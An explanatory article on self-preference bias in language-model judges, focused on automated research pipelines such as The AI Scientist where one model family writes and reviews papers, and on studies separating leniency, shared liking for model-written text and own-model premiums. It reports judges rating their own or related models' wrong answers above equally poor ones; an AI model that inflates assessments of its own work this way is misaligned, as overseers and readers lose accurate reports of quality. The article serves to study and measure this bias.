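# Self-preference bias when research agents and their reviewers share a model family

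## How one model comes to write and review the same paper

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to score its own output higher than the quality of that output warrants. The term covers several different effects. The bias matters for automated science because some systems now use one language model to write a research paper and the same model, or a close relative, to review it. Journals do not ask authors to referee their own submissions, but the builders of these systems have mostly ended up with a similar arrangement for practical reasons.

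A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word-piece from the ones before it. By itself, it answers one prompt at a time. An agent is software that calls a language model repeatedly, feeds the results back to it, and connects it to tools such as a code interpreter or a literature search. A research agent runs a research project and writes the paper. An automated reviewer is a language model prompted or trained to review and score a paper as a referee would. It is one kind of judge, the general term for any language model that scores texts or chooses between them.

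These definitions don't require separate models. One model can write a paper and then review it, with only the prompt changed. Even if a different model reviews the paper, it may belong to the same model family, which is a set of models from one developer's line that share training data, methods or a common ancestor. By this definition, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini belong to one family, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 belong to another.

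### The AI Scientist, step by step

The AI Scientist is a good example because its developers have described it in three papers and released the code. The first paper, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024), presents a system that starts from a template, a small working experiment that a person has already coded. One template trains a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes research ideas, scores them for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to rule out ideas too close to existing work. Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, then edits the template and runs the experiments, making up to four more attempts if the code crashes. Next, the system fills in a blank conference paper section by section, searches for references, trims repetition and fixes formatting errors. A finished paper cost about $10 to $15.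 The last step is the review.

In the 2024 experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote papers, and GPT-4o reviewed all of the papers. Three of the writers therefore had a reviewer from another model family, while GPT-4o reviewed the 45 papers it had completed itself across three topics.

The second version, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), dropped the template. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the experiment code, GPT-4o to criticise figures and captions, and reasoning models such as o1 (models that work through a problem at length before answering) to reflect on the draft and improve it. The paper's list of models includes none for a final review score. For the main evaluation, the team picked three manuscripts and submitted them, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations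 (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Human referees gave one of the three scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

The current account is Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Nature published the work on 26 March 2026 with the authors in a different order, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The system still goes from idea to experiments to manuscript to review, but different models now do different jobs:

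- OpenAI's o3 generates the ideas and criticises the code during experiments.
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code. It produces several versions of an experiment in parallel, and the system runs them all and discards or repairs the ones that fail. GPT-4o compares the survivors and picks which to develop further. The process passes through four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed.
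- A reasoning model "such as" o1 writes the manuscript, and GPT-4o checks the figures against their captions.
- OpenAI's o4-mini reviews the result.

GPT-4o therefore acts as a judge in this pipeline well before the final review, because it selects which experiments to keep. The paper's code comes from Anthropic's model, but its idea and prose come from OpenAI's, and the reviewer reads the prose. With o1 as the writer, o4-mini is reviewing text by a model from its own family.

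This looks more like convenience than design. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* explains that Yamada and colleagues contributed the pipeline that orchestrates existing models. They chose o4-mini because it was cheap and did best in a trial of four candidate reviewers, three of them from OpenAI. Neither reason concerns how much it differs from the model that wrote the paper.

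### Checking the reviewer against human decisions

The Automated Reviewer, as the 2026 paper calls it, reads the text of the PDF and follows the referee guidelines of NeurIPS, another of the field's top conferences. It returns scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence level, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. The system runs o4-mini five times on the same paper with the same prompt, then once more as area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the referees' reports, to merge the five reviews into one. Because all six passes use the same model, combining the reviews can cancel out random variation but not a preference they share.

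To assess the decisions, the team compared them with the real decisions on papers at ICLR, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. What counts as a good match depends on how often human referees agree with each other. They disagree a great deal, and the best measurement of that disagreement comes from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS.

In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which the organisers of a machine learning conference copied a random 10% of submissions and sent the two copies to separate committees, neither of which knew about the duplication. Of the 882 duplicated papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203, or 23%. Committees deciding at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on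 about 35%. Around half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

That experiment can be used to score human reviewing by treating one committee's decisions as the truth and grading the other's against them. Yamada and colleagues exclude the 118 withdrawn papers, leaving 764. Both committees accepted 99 of these and both rejected 462, which gives an accuracy of 73%.

Plain accuracy flatters a lazy reviewer, though, because most submissions fail and rejecting everything is usually right. The papers on The AI Scientist therefore lean on two other measures. Balanced accuracy averages the share of truly accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of truly rejected papers that it rejects, so rejecting everything earns only 0.5. For the second NeurIPS committee the two shares are 99 out of 206 and 462 out of 558. (They average 0.654; the paper prints 0.66.)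 F1 combines precision, the fraction of the reviewer's acceptances that were correct, with recall, the fraction of truly accepted papers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second committee had a precision of 99 out of 195 and a recall of 99 out of 206, which gives 0.49.

| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
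|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-4o (Lu and colleagues) | 500 from ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 31% | 39% |
| o4-mini (Yamada and colleagues) | 1,000 from ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 45% | 17% |
| o4-mini (Yamada and colleagues) | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 52% | 17% |

The last row is the cleanest test because the 2025 decisions came after o4-mini's training ended, while those from 2017 to 2024 may have been in its training data. Balanced accuracy falls from 0.69 on the earlier decisions to 0.66 on the 2025 ones, so memorised decisions probably helped little, if at all.

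Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where several of the authors work, says that the reviewer "matches human performance". That is fair for balanced accuracy, but the reviewer makes different kinds of mistakes. Human committees mostly err by rejecting papers that another committee would have accepted, whereas o4-mini accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected.

The F1 comparison is also weaker than it looks, because F1 tends to rise with the share of acceptable papers in the pool. About 35% of the papers in the 2017–2024 set had been accepted, so a reviewer that accepted every paper would score about 0.52, above the human 0.49. At NeurIPS the share was 27%. On that mix, o4-mini's F1 would drop to about 0.54 with its error rates from the 2017–2024 set, or 0.51 with its 2025 rates, both close to the human score. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the two pools differ and that this could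 explain the higher F1. They add that no better comparison exists, since no other major machine-learning conference releases all its decisions and nobody has repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021.

The reviewer's strictness depends heavily on how the developers word the prompt. In the team's trials of a single o4-mini review, adding an instruction to reject when uncertain cut the share of conference-rejected papers that the reviewer accepted from 45% to 18%. It also raised the share of conference-accepted papers that the reviewer rejected from 15% to 41%, so balanced accuracy barely changed. Under the standard conference prompt, the reviewer scored all three workshop manuscripts below the acceptance threshold. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, it scored one above the threshold, the same one that the human referees had liked. This is encouraging, but three papers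 is a small sample. Also, every paper in the table was submitted to a conference for human authors, so those results don't show how the reviewer treats work from a research agent.

### Four uses for a score

Once a pipeline has a cheap reviewer (Lu and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-4o review at 25 to 50 cents), it can use the reviewer's scores in four places.

Review scores are mainly used in The AI Scientist papers to report results. In 2024, the team used GPT-4o's average scores to compare the four writer models. In 2026, o4-mini graded papers from eleven core models, five of them from OpenAI, and the team used the scores to argue that better models produce better papers. An inflated score here misleads readers of the results but doesn't change the graded paper.

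Automated reviewers can also choose among drafts. Research agents write many drafts that go unused, and the manuscript that passed the workshop's review was one of 24 write-ups of the same idea. People chose it by checking whether the code ran, whether the experiment fitted the idea and whether the formatting was sound. But the 2024 paper already describes using automated reviews to select the best work for a growing archive of discoveries. If an automated reviewer chooses the draft, its preferences determine which one anyone else sees.

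A third use is to guide revision. The review can go back to the writer as a list of things to fix, or it can inform the next round of ideas, where the prompt can include the scores of earlier papers. Lu and colleagues describe both in their 2024 paper, but they did not use reviews to inform new ideas in their own experiments. They generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews so that they could run more in parallel.

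Finally, a developer can use scores to train the next writer, either on highly rated papers or on the ratings themselves. Training differs from the other uses of scores because it changes the model, not just the current paper.

In the first three uses, the reviewer's score affects what happens to the papers but doesn't change the model that writes them. That score can depend on the quality of the experiment, the wording of the prompt, or some affinity between the model that wrote the text and the model reading it. In 2024, GPT-4o reviewed 45 papers it had written itself, and o4-mini can now end up reviewing papers written by o1. When the writer and reviewer come from the same model family, how much of the score is due to that?

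## Own-model preference, family preference and a general liking for model-written text

GPT-4o may give a GPT-4o paper a high score without favouring its own work. It may give high scores to every paper, or to model-written text in general. Distinguishing these explanations from favouritism requires four terms.

Leniency is a judge's tendency to score all text higher than human reviewers do, whoever wrote it. It varies a lot between models and can be negative. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which compared model and human ratings in global health, found GPT-5 much harsher than people and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more lenient. GPT-5's odds of giving a higher rating were 0.33 times the human odds, and Gemini's were 5.81 times the human odds.

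Shared liking for model-written text is a preference for model-written over human-written text that judges of all families share. The own-model premium is the extra score a judge gives its own text after adjusting for the writer's general appeal and the judge's leniency. The family premium is the same extra score for text by a different model in the judge's family. GPT-4o could have shown an own-model premium when it reviewed its own papers for The AI Scientist, while o4-mini reviewing a paper by o1 could show a family premium but not an own-model premium.

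### Adding up a score

Researchers usually separate these effects by assuming that they add up:

score = mean + writer effect + judge effect + own-model term + family term

The mean is the average of all the scores. The writer effect is how far one writer's papers score above or below that mean, on average across judges. The judge effect is how far one judge's scores are above or below the mean, on average across all writers' papers. The own-model term applies only when the writer and the judge are the same model, and the family term applies only when they are different models from the same family. Noise is the part of a score that the other terms don't account for.

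Leniency and shared liking have no separate terms. Judge effects compare judges only with each other, so measuring leniency requires human scores of the same papers. Shared liking is part of the writer effects. It is the gap between model judges' scores for model-written and human-written papers, minus the same gap in human reviewers' scores.

Scores from a single judge can't separate these terms. If GPT-4o is the only reviewer, every score contains the same mean and judge effect. For GPT-4o's own papers, the writer effect and the own-model term always appear together, so the data fit equally well whether GPT-4o writes unusually good papers or overrates its own. Adding a different model as a second judge helps because its scores for those papers include the writer effect without the own-model term.

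Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how large the mistake can be. They had models from four families judge pairs of answers, and first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. On that measure Qwen looked strongly biased (+0.160) and Yi looked neutral (−0.004). But the measure mostly tracked how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. When they held the answers' family fixed and compared the judges instead, Qwen and Yi both came out at +0.076. Qwen's strong answers had exaggerated its bias, and Yi's weak ones had hidden an equally large one. (These are family premiums, since no judge scored its own answers.)

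Holding the text fixed creates a different problem if the judges give scores, because a lenient judge will score its own text higher than outside judges do even if it has no favourites. One solution is to compare ranks, since adding a point to every score doesn't change a judge's ranking. The main measure in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, is the average rank that outside judges give an answer minus the rank that the answer's own model gives it.

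Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) encountered leniency with current models in *DistressBench*, where three judges marked replies from 25 models to simulated conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Llama 4 Maverick showed a large raw gap in its own favour, but it was lenient with every model, scoring 0.075 above the judges' average on a scale from 0 to 1. After an adjustment for this leniency, its score for its own replies was 0.009 lower than the additive model predicts. It also ranked itself last of the 25. The largest own-model residual among the three judges was +0.012, for Claude Opus 4.8, within the ordinary scatter of 0.016. With only three judges, the fit absorbs about a third of any real own-model premium, so these residuals are slightly too small, but they would still be small after correction.

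In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and judge one another's answers, and had human raters score the same answers. Their regression predicts a judge's score from the human score, with separate terms for the judge's baseline leniency, its own text and its family's text. The own-model term was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B. Because all nine writers were models, the regression would count a general liking for model-written text as leniency if that liking applied equally to all nine. Distinguishing this liking from leniency requires some human-written text.

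### An invented example

In this invented example, human reviewers give every paper in a pool 4.6 out of 10, whoever wrote it. Model A gives the human-written papers 5.9, those by a model from another family 6.4, and its own 6.7.

A's papers are therefore inflated by 2.1, the gap between 6.7 and 4.6. Of this, 1.3 is leniency, because A adds that much even to papers by people. Another 0.5 is shared liking, the extra amount A adds to papers by an unrelated model. The remaining 0.3 is the own-model premium.

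That last step needs a second judge, since models in general might prefer A's papers to the other family's. Suppose model B, from a different family than A, gives the human-written papers 4.9 and A's papers 5.4. B scores A's papers 0.5 above the human-written ones, and A scores them 0.8 above. The 0.3 difference is the part of A's preference for its own papers that B doesn't share.

| Part of the score for A's papers | A reviews | B reviews |
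|---|---|---|
| Human score | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Leniency | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Shared liking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own-model premium | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 6.7 | 5.4 |

Replacing A with B cuts the inflation from 2.1 to 0.8. Of that 1.3-point improvement, 1.0 comes from B being stricter, and a stricter model from A's own family could have provided that part too. A cross-family reviewer with a leniency of 2.0 would give A's papers 7.1, which is more inflated than the score A gives them. The shared liking for model-written text adds 0.5 in all of these cases.

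The parts also matter in different situations. Leniency can push a paper over an acceptance threshold, but it doesn't change which of two papers scores higher. The shared liking for model-written text affects that ranking when a model's paper competes with a person's, and the own-model premium affects it when papers from different models compete.

### Products, abstracts and films

The best-known evidence that models share a liking for model-written text comes from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then generated their own versions. For products, the models were given the title and a list of features. For abstracts, they were given the full paper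 without its abstract and a target of roughly the original length, because their abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long. For films, they were given only the title and year.

The same five models acted as judges. Each saw a human-written and a model-written description of the same item and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. The team showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. Human research assistants were given the same task for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts, without knowing who had written each description.

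| How often each group chose the model-written option | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4, abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, abstracts | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% |

The gap between model and human preference is very large for products and much smaller for abstracts, the category closest to research papers. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the originals, and GPT-4's 78% preference for them was only 17 percentage points higher than theirs. The human comparison used only 13 assistants, with six for each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

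Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the judges may have reacted to style or more polished writing without recognising that a model wrote it. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that they count only the part of the preference that exceeds the human one, and that experts wrote most of the product descriptions and abstracts. They accepted that the models might be responding to a characteristic AI style. Either cause would count when measuring a shared liking, but the cause matters for whether the preference is deserved.

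None of this shows that a model prefers its own writing to another model's. The first version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", which invites that reading. Its figures for abstracts show why the reading doesn't follow:

| Judge | Chose GPT-3.5's abstract over the human one | Chose GPT-4's abstract over the human one |
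|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 77% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 17 and 18 points more often than GPT-3.5's, respectively. On average, the two judges chose their own abstracts 64.5% of the time and each other's 65% of the time, so there is no sign of own-model preference. The same calculation for products gives about six points in favour of a judge's own text. Two models are too few to tell whether either difference is more than noise. Both also come from OpenAI, so an equally large family preference would cancel out any own-model preference.

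### Testing for an own-model premium

The 2025 data allow a better test because all five models both wrote and judged. The results for each type of item form a five-by-five grid of writers and judges, with each model's judgments of its own text on the diagonal. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three grids from the counts in the original team's public repository, which cover 21,828 valid choices, and fitted the additive model to them.

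In a complete grid like this, the own-model premium is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others. Every model appears once as writer and once as judge on the diagonal, and four times in each role off it. A model that writes unusually appealing text or gives unusually high scores therefore raises both averages equally, which leaves the premium unchanged.

| Items | Judging its own text | Judging other models' text | Own-model premium |
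|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 |
| All three together | | | +0.019 |

The pooled premium of +0.019 means a judge picked its own model's version about two more times per hundred choices. The 95% interval, from −0.008 to 0.046, includes zero.

Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether the premium could be due to chance. The test shuffles the judges' names, which changes which judge counts as "self" for each writer, and then recalculates the premium. Five judges allow 120 arrangements, including the true one. If models favoured their own text, the true arrangement should produce one of the largest premiums. In the pooled data, 17 of the 120 arrangements gave a premium at least as large as the real one (p = 0.14). For abstracts, 89 of the 120 arrangements did so.

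A test can also fail to find a premium because it has too little data. To check for this, Żatuchin added artificial premiums to simulated versions of the grids and counted how often the test detected them. It detected a premium of 0.05 in 97% of the pooled simulations and in 88% of those for abstracts alone. An own-model premium of 0.05 is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the test could easily have missed one of 0.02 or 0.03.

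If all 21,828 choices are instead counted as independent observations, the pooled premium is nearly four standard errors above zero. This result comes from the films, since products and abstracts alone average almost exactly zero. Żatuchin reports the pooled result but rejects it because the grid cells vary about four times as much as independent choices would. The film data also vary between runs. In three runs of one cell, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, which seems a good enough reason to prefer the cautious test.

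The tendency to pick a text by its position could also distort the result. Order determined 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about its own product descriptions, against 26% for other models' descriptions, which made its preference for its own text look much weaker than it was. But when Żatuchin kept only the choices that stayed the same in both orders, the average gap between own and other text hardly changed across the four rows where the records allowed this check.

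*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant average self-preference across ten judges after accounting for each judge's severity and the quality of what it judged, but the effect varied a lot between judges. A pipeline usually relies on one reviewer, so an average close to zero is only limited evidence that its reviewer is unbiased.

These grids are limited evidence about research agents. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a vendor, so the estimated family premium of −0.022 rests on a single pair and means very little. The judges chose between two short abstracts and never scored a complete paper, and there is no simple way to convert two choices in a hundred into points on a ten-point review scale. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and declares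 that the question bears on its business. If models share one taste, a company can write one text for all of them. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

### A larger premium in question answering

Żatuchin knows of only one other published grid of this kind, and it shows a much larger premium. It comes from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), a study of how models answer questions when given two conflicting passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. In the questions behind this grid, the Wikipedia passage leads to the correct answer and the model-written passage to a wrong one. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each wrote passages, and each answered questions using them.

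The study measures reliance on the model-written passage like this:

(answers from the model's passage − answers from Wikipedia) / (answers from either)

The score ranges from −1, if every answer comes from Wikipedia, to 1, if every answer comes from the model-written passage. It averaged 0.595 when a model read its own passage and 0.447 when it read another model's, a difference of 0.148. This means models followed their own passages about 80% of the time and other models' about 72% of the time. Shuffling the four models' names gives 24 possible arrangements, and none of the other 23 produced a difference as large as the real one. The p-value is therefore 1/24, or about 0.042, the lowest this test can give with four models.

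Part of models' preference for their own text seems to be a preference for text from their family. Models scored 0.555 on passages by the other model in their family, nearly as high as on their own, and 0.393 on passages from the other family. This comparison covers only two families, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

The two grids also measure different things. Laurito and colleagues gave a judge two descriptions of an item and asked which it would recommend, while the question-answering study recorded which passage a model believed. A model's own passage tends to repeat what the model already believes, so Żatuchin argues that the question-answering study can't separate a preference for one's own text from agreement with one's existing beliefs. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, Żatuchin says, both descriptions draw on the same facts. That is true of products and abstracts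 but less so of films, where the models had only a title and a year and had to fill in the plot from memory. Films also had the largest premium of the three, which fits the idea that models favor text matching their existing beliefs, but the film data are noisy enough that this could be a coincidence.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* tested this explanation by asking the models the same questions without any passages and keeping only the cases where a model's unaided answer differed from the answers it gave with either passage. For GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2, the two models with full results for this check, the own-model premium fell only from 0.13 to about 0.12. On a second set of questions it stayed at 0.11. Agreement with a model's prior answer therefore explains little of the premium, at least for these two models.

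Another weakness of the question-answering grid is that the researchers built a separate set of questions for each pairing of writer and reader, so some of the difference between cells may come from the questions. In the experiment with products, abstracts and films, every judge saw the same items.

A reviewer's job overlaps with both experiments. Reviewers assess how well a paper presents its work, as the judges did with abstracts, but they also decide whether to believe its claims. A negligible own-model preference on abstracts doesn't rule out a larger one when reviewers judge whether a result is correct.

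## When favouring one's own output is a bias and when it is deserved

The usual argument for calling a judge biased is short:

1. The judge prefers its own answer to a rival's.
2. Its own answer is no better than the rival's.
3. Therefore, the judge is biased towards itself.

A judge may often prefer its own answers because it is biased or because it writes well. Counting how often it prefers them is easy, but showing that they are no better than the alternatives is much harder, and studies of self-preference tend to fail at this step.

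A model's preference for its own output can be partly deserved and partly biased. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Claude Opus ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. Much of that preference looks deserved, because the outside judges also ranked Opus first. But Opus placed its answers 0.97 ranks higher than the outside judges did.

The question goes back at least to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that model judges favour their own answers. The paper compared how often six models won under different model judges and under human judges. The human votes provide a standard of quality, because if a model wins as often with human judges as when it judges itself, people share its preference. Human votes are expensive,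 though, so later researchers looked for other standards.

### Questions with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks where a computer can check the answer: 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and programming exercises with tests. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. They judged each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

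Models that did better on a task also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tasks. To find out how much of this preference was deserved, Chen and colleagues looked at cases where either the judge's answer or its rival's was right, but not both. They measured how often a judge's votes for itself were correct, and how often it voted for itself when only the rival was right.

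| Judge | Task | Share of votes for itself that were correct | Voted for itself when only the rival was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Programming | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Programming | 81.0% | 44.1% |

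Both percentages can be high because they are calculated over different cases. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another on 100 questions, exactly one of the two is right each time, and the judge's answer is right on 90. If it votes for itself on 88 of those 90 and on 7 of the other 10, then 93% of its votes for itself are correct, but it still votes for itself on 70% of the questions it got wrong.

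The share of deserved votes also depends on how strong the rival is. Most of the seven rivals were weak, so Qwen2.5 72B could easily deserve its own vote. GPT-4o was the strongest, and against it only 45% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself were correct on general knowledge, and 40% on programming. A research agent's paper may well compete with papers by equally good writers, so these lower figures are probably more relevant.

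The 86.2% figure for maths also needs some caution, because it gives each rival equal weight. Qwen2.5 72B backed its own wrong answer every time against five of the rivals. These were weaker models that would rarely have solved a problem it got wrong, so the 100% rates probably rest on a few cases. Against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, it backed its own wrong answer about half the time.

Chen and colleagues also let the judges reason before giving a verdict. On maths, Qwen2.5 7B chose its own wrong answers 57% of the time when it gave its verdict immediately and 19% when it reasoned step by step. The improvement was much smaller on general knowledge, where Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 48% to 41%.

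### Quality without an answer key

Most writing has no answer key, so researchers have to rely on other judges for a standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for open-ended instructions, truthfulness and translation from German. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a majority vote on the better answer by three models with no stake in the comparison, which gives the "gold" judgment. A judge shows self-preference to the extent that it favours its own answers more than the gold judges favour them.

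This method removes the advantage a judge's answers deserve for being better, provided that the gold judges can recognise better answers. The gold judges agreed only moderately, with pairwise kappas of 0.60 to 0.68 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They are also language models and may share the judge's preferences. If they do, the method will count some undeserved self-preference as deserved.

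*Beyond the Surface* also tests the role of style. Rewriting both answers in the same style cut the measured self-preference by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin. Whether the part due to style was undeserved depends on what the judgment is for. A paper deserves credit for clear writing, but not for habits of phrasing that only one model family likes.

The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores, which avoids the circularity of using models to check models, and still gave some judges a positive own-model term. Roytburg and colleagues object that this kind of regression doesn't separate harmful self-preference from legitimate self-preference. A positive average effect could arise because a judge is too generous to its own bad answers or because it recognises its good ones more reliably than the human raters did.

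Other tests with human scores give conflicting results. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares each judge's scores with human scores of the same answers and subtracts the average deviation of judges from outside the family. The remaining preference ranged from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations across three model families, and none differed significantly from zero. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, makes a similar comparison using human labels and six control judges, and finds a positive preference in most pairs of a judge and a related writer.

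### Swapping one wrong answer for another

Even a judge that prefers its own inferior answer may not be biased towards itself. If it couldn't solve the problem, it may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. A judge that guesses will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and Chen and colleagues' method would record that as a harmful self-preference of 50%. The argument at the start of this section therefore also requires that the judge would not have preferred an equally bad answer from another source.

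Roytburg and colleagues test this premise directly:

1. They take a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right.
2. They show the judge both answers without names, in both orders, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. They find another model that also got the question wrong and substitute its answer for the judge's.
4. They record the probability that the judge votes for the substitute.
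5. They subtract the second probability from the first.

The difference should be about zero if the judge is only guessing and positive if it favours its own text. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, the test uses answers that neutral model judges rated worse than the reference.

The team applied this control to four earlier experiments, including both Chen studies, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. They conclude that uncertainty accounts for, on average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference. They also report that half of the results lose statistical significance and that 44% show no bias or a negative one. Their published results roughly match these last two figures, as 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task are still significant and 21 are at or below zero.

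The introduction and conclusion both give 89.6% as the part the control removes. The individual results support this, since the percentage reductions average exactly 89.6% over the 50 combinations outside news summarisation, and 93.5% with the four news summarisation combinations included. The abstract instead applies the 89.6% to the results that survive the test, which would mean nearly the opposite.

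That average hides a lot of variation:

| Judge and task | Voted for its own worse answer | Voted for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
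| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

GPT-4 was more likely to vote for another model's poor summary than for its own. Results like this count as reductions of more than 100%, so they offset the judges that favour their own output. The remaining 10% therefore combines substantial self-preference in some judges with none, or the reverse, in others. Larger models still tend to show more self-preference, as Chen and colleagues had found.

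Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge by different reasoning, because a substitute that was more obviously wrong than the judge's own answer could make the judge look biased. Averaged over the three tasks with answer keys, the difference was still 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B. Agreement with the conclusion can't explain these differences, because both answers had the same conclusion. For most of the other judges, the difference was zero or negative.

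Some substitutes came from the judge's own family, which would hide part of the bias if judges favour related models. Leaving those substitutes out barely changed the results.

The control also weakens the case for using reasoning to reduce the bias. When Qwen2.5 14B reasoned before judging maths answers, its preference for its own mistakes over other models' mistakes rose from −2.8 points to +18.4. For Qwen2.5 7B on general knowledge, the same preference fell from +10.3 to −4.8. Reasoning may help a judge make fewer mistakes overall without reliably making it fairer to other models.

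### Twenty judges and answers of similar quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to satisfy the second premise by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer out of 10, and the team paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25.

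Each model then judged its own answers against the matched ones. Yang and colleagues counted a vote only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. Their baseline was how often the judge consistently chose a designated answer when other models had written both. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.229.

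Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. The twenty biases average only +0.017, so a study reporting only the mean would show almost no bias.

This is good evidence that judges differ, but the individual scores are less certain. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, twice the gap the team allowed between "equal" answers. Human experts who grouped a sample of difficult cases by quality agreed with the automated method on 79.8% of pairs. Some of the matched answers were therefore probably not equal, and a model whose answers were better than their scores would look biased for preferring them.

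Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for judges that pick answers by position, since those judges rarely make the same choice twice. It doesn't remove the writer effect, although they argue that it removes general preferences for style and length. If all judges prefer LongCat's writing style to those of GPT-5 and Gemini, LongCat's votes for itself will rise without a matching rise in its baseline.

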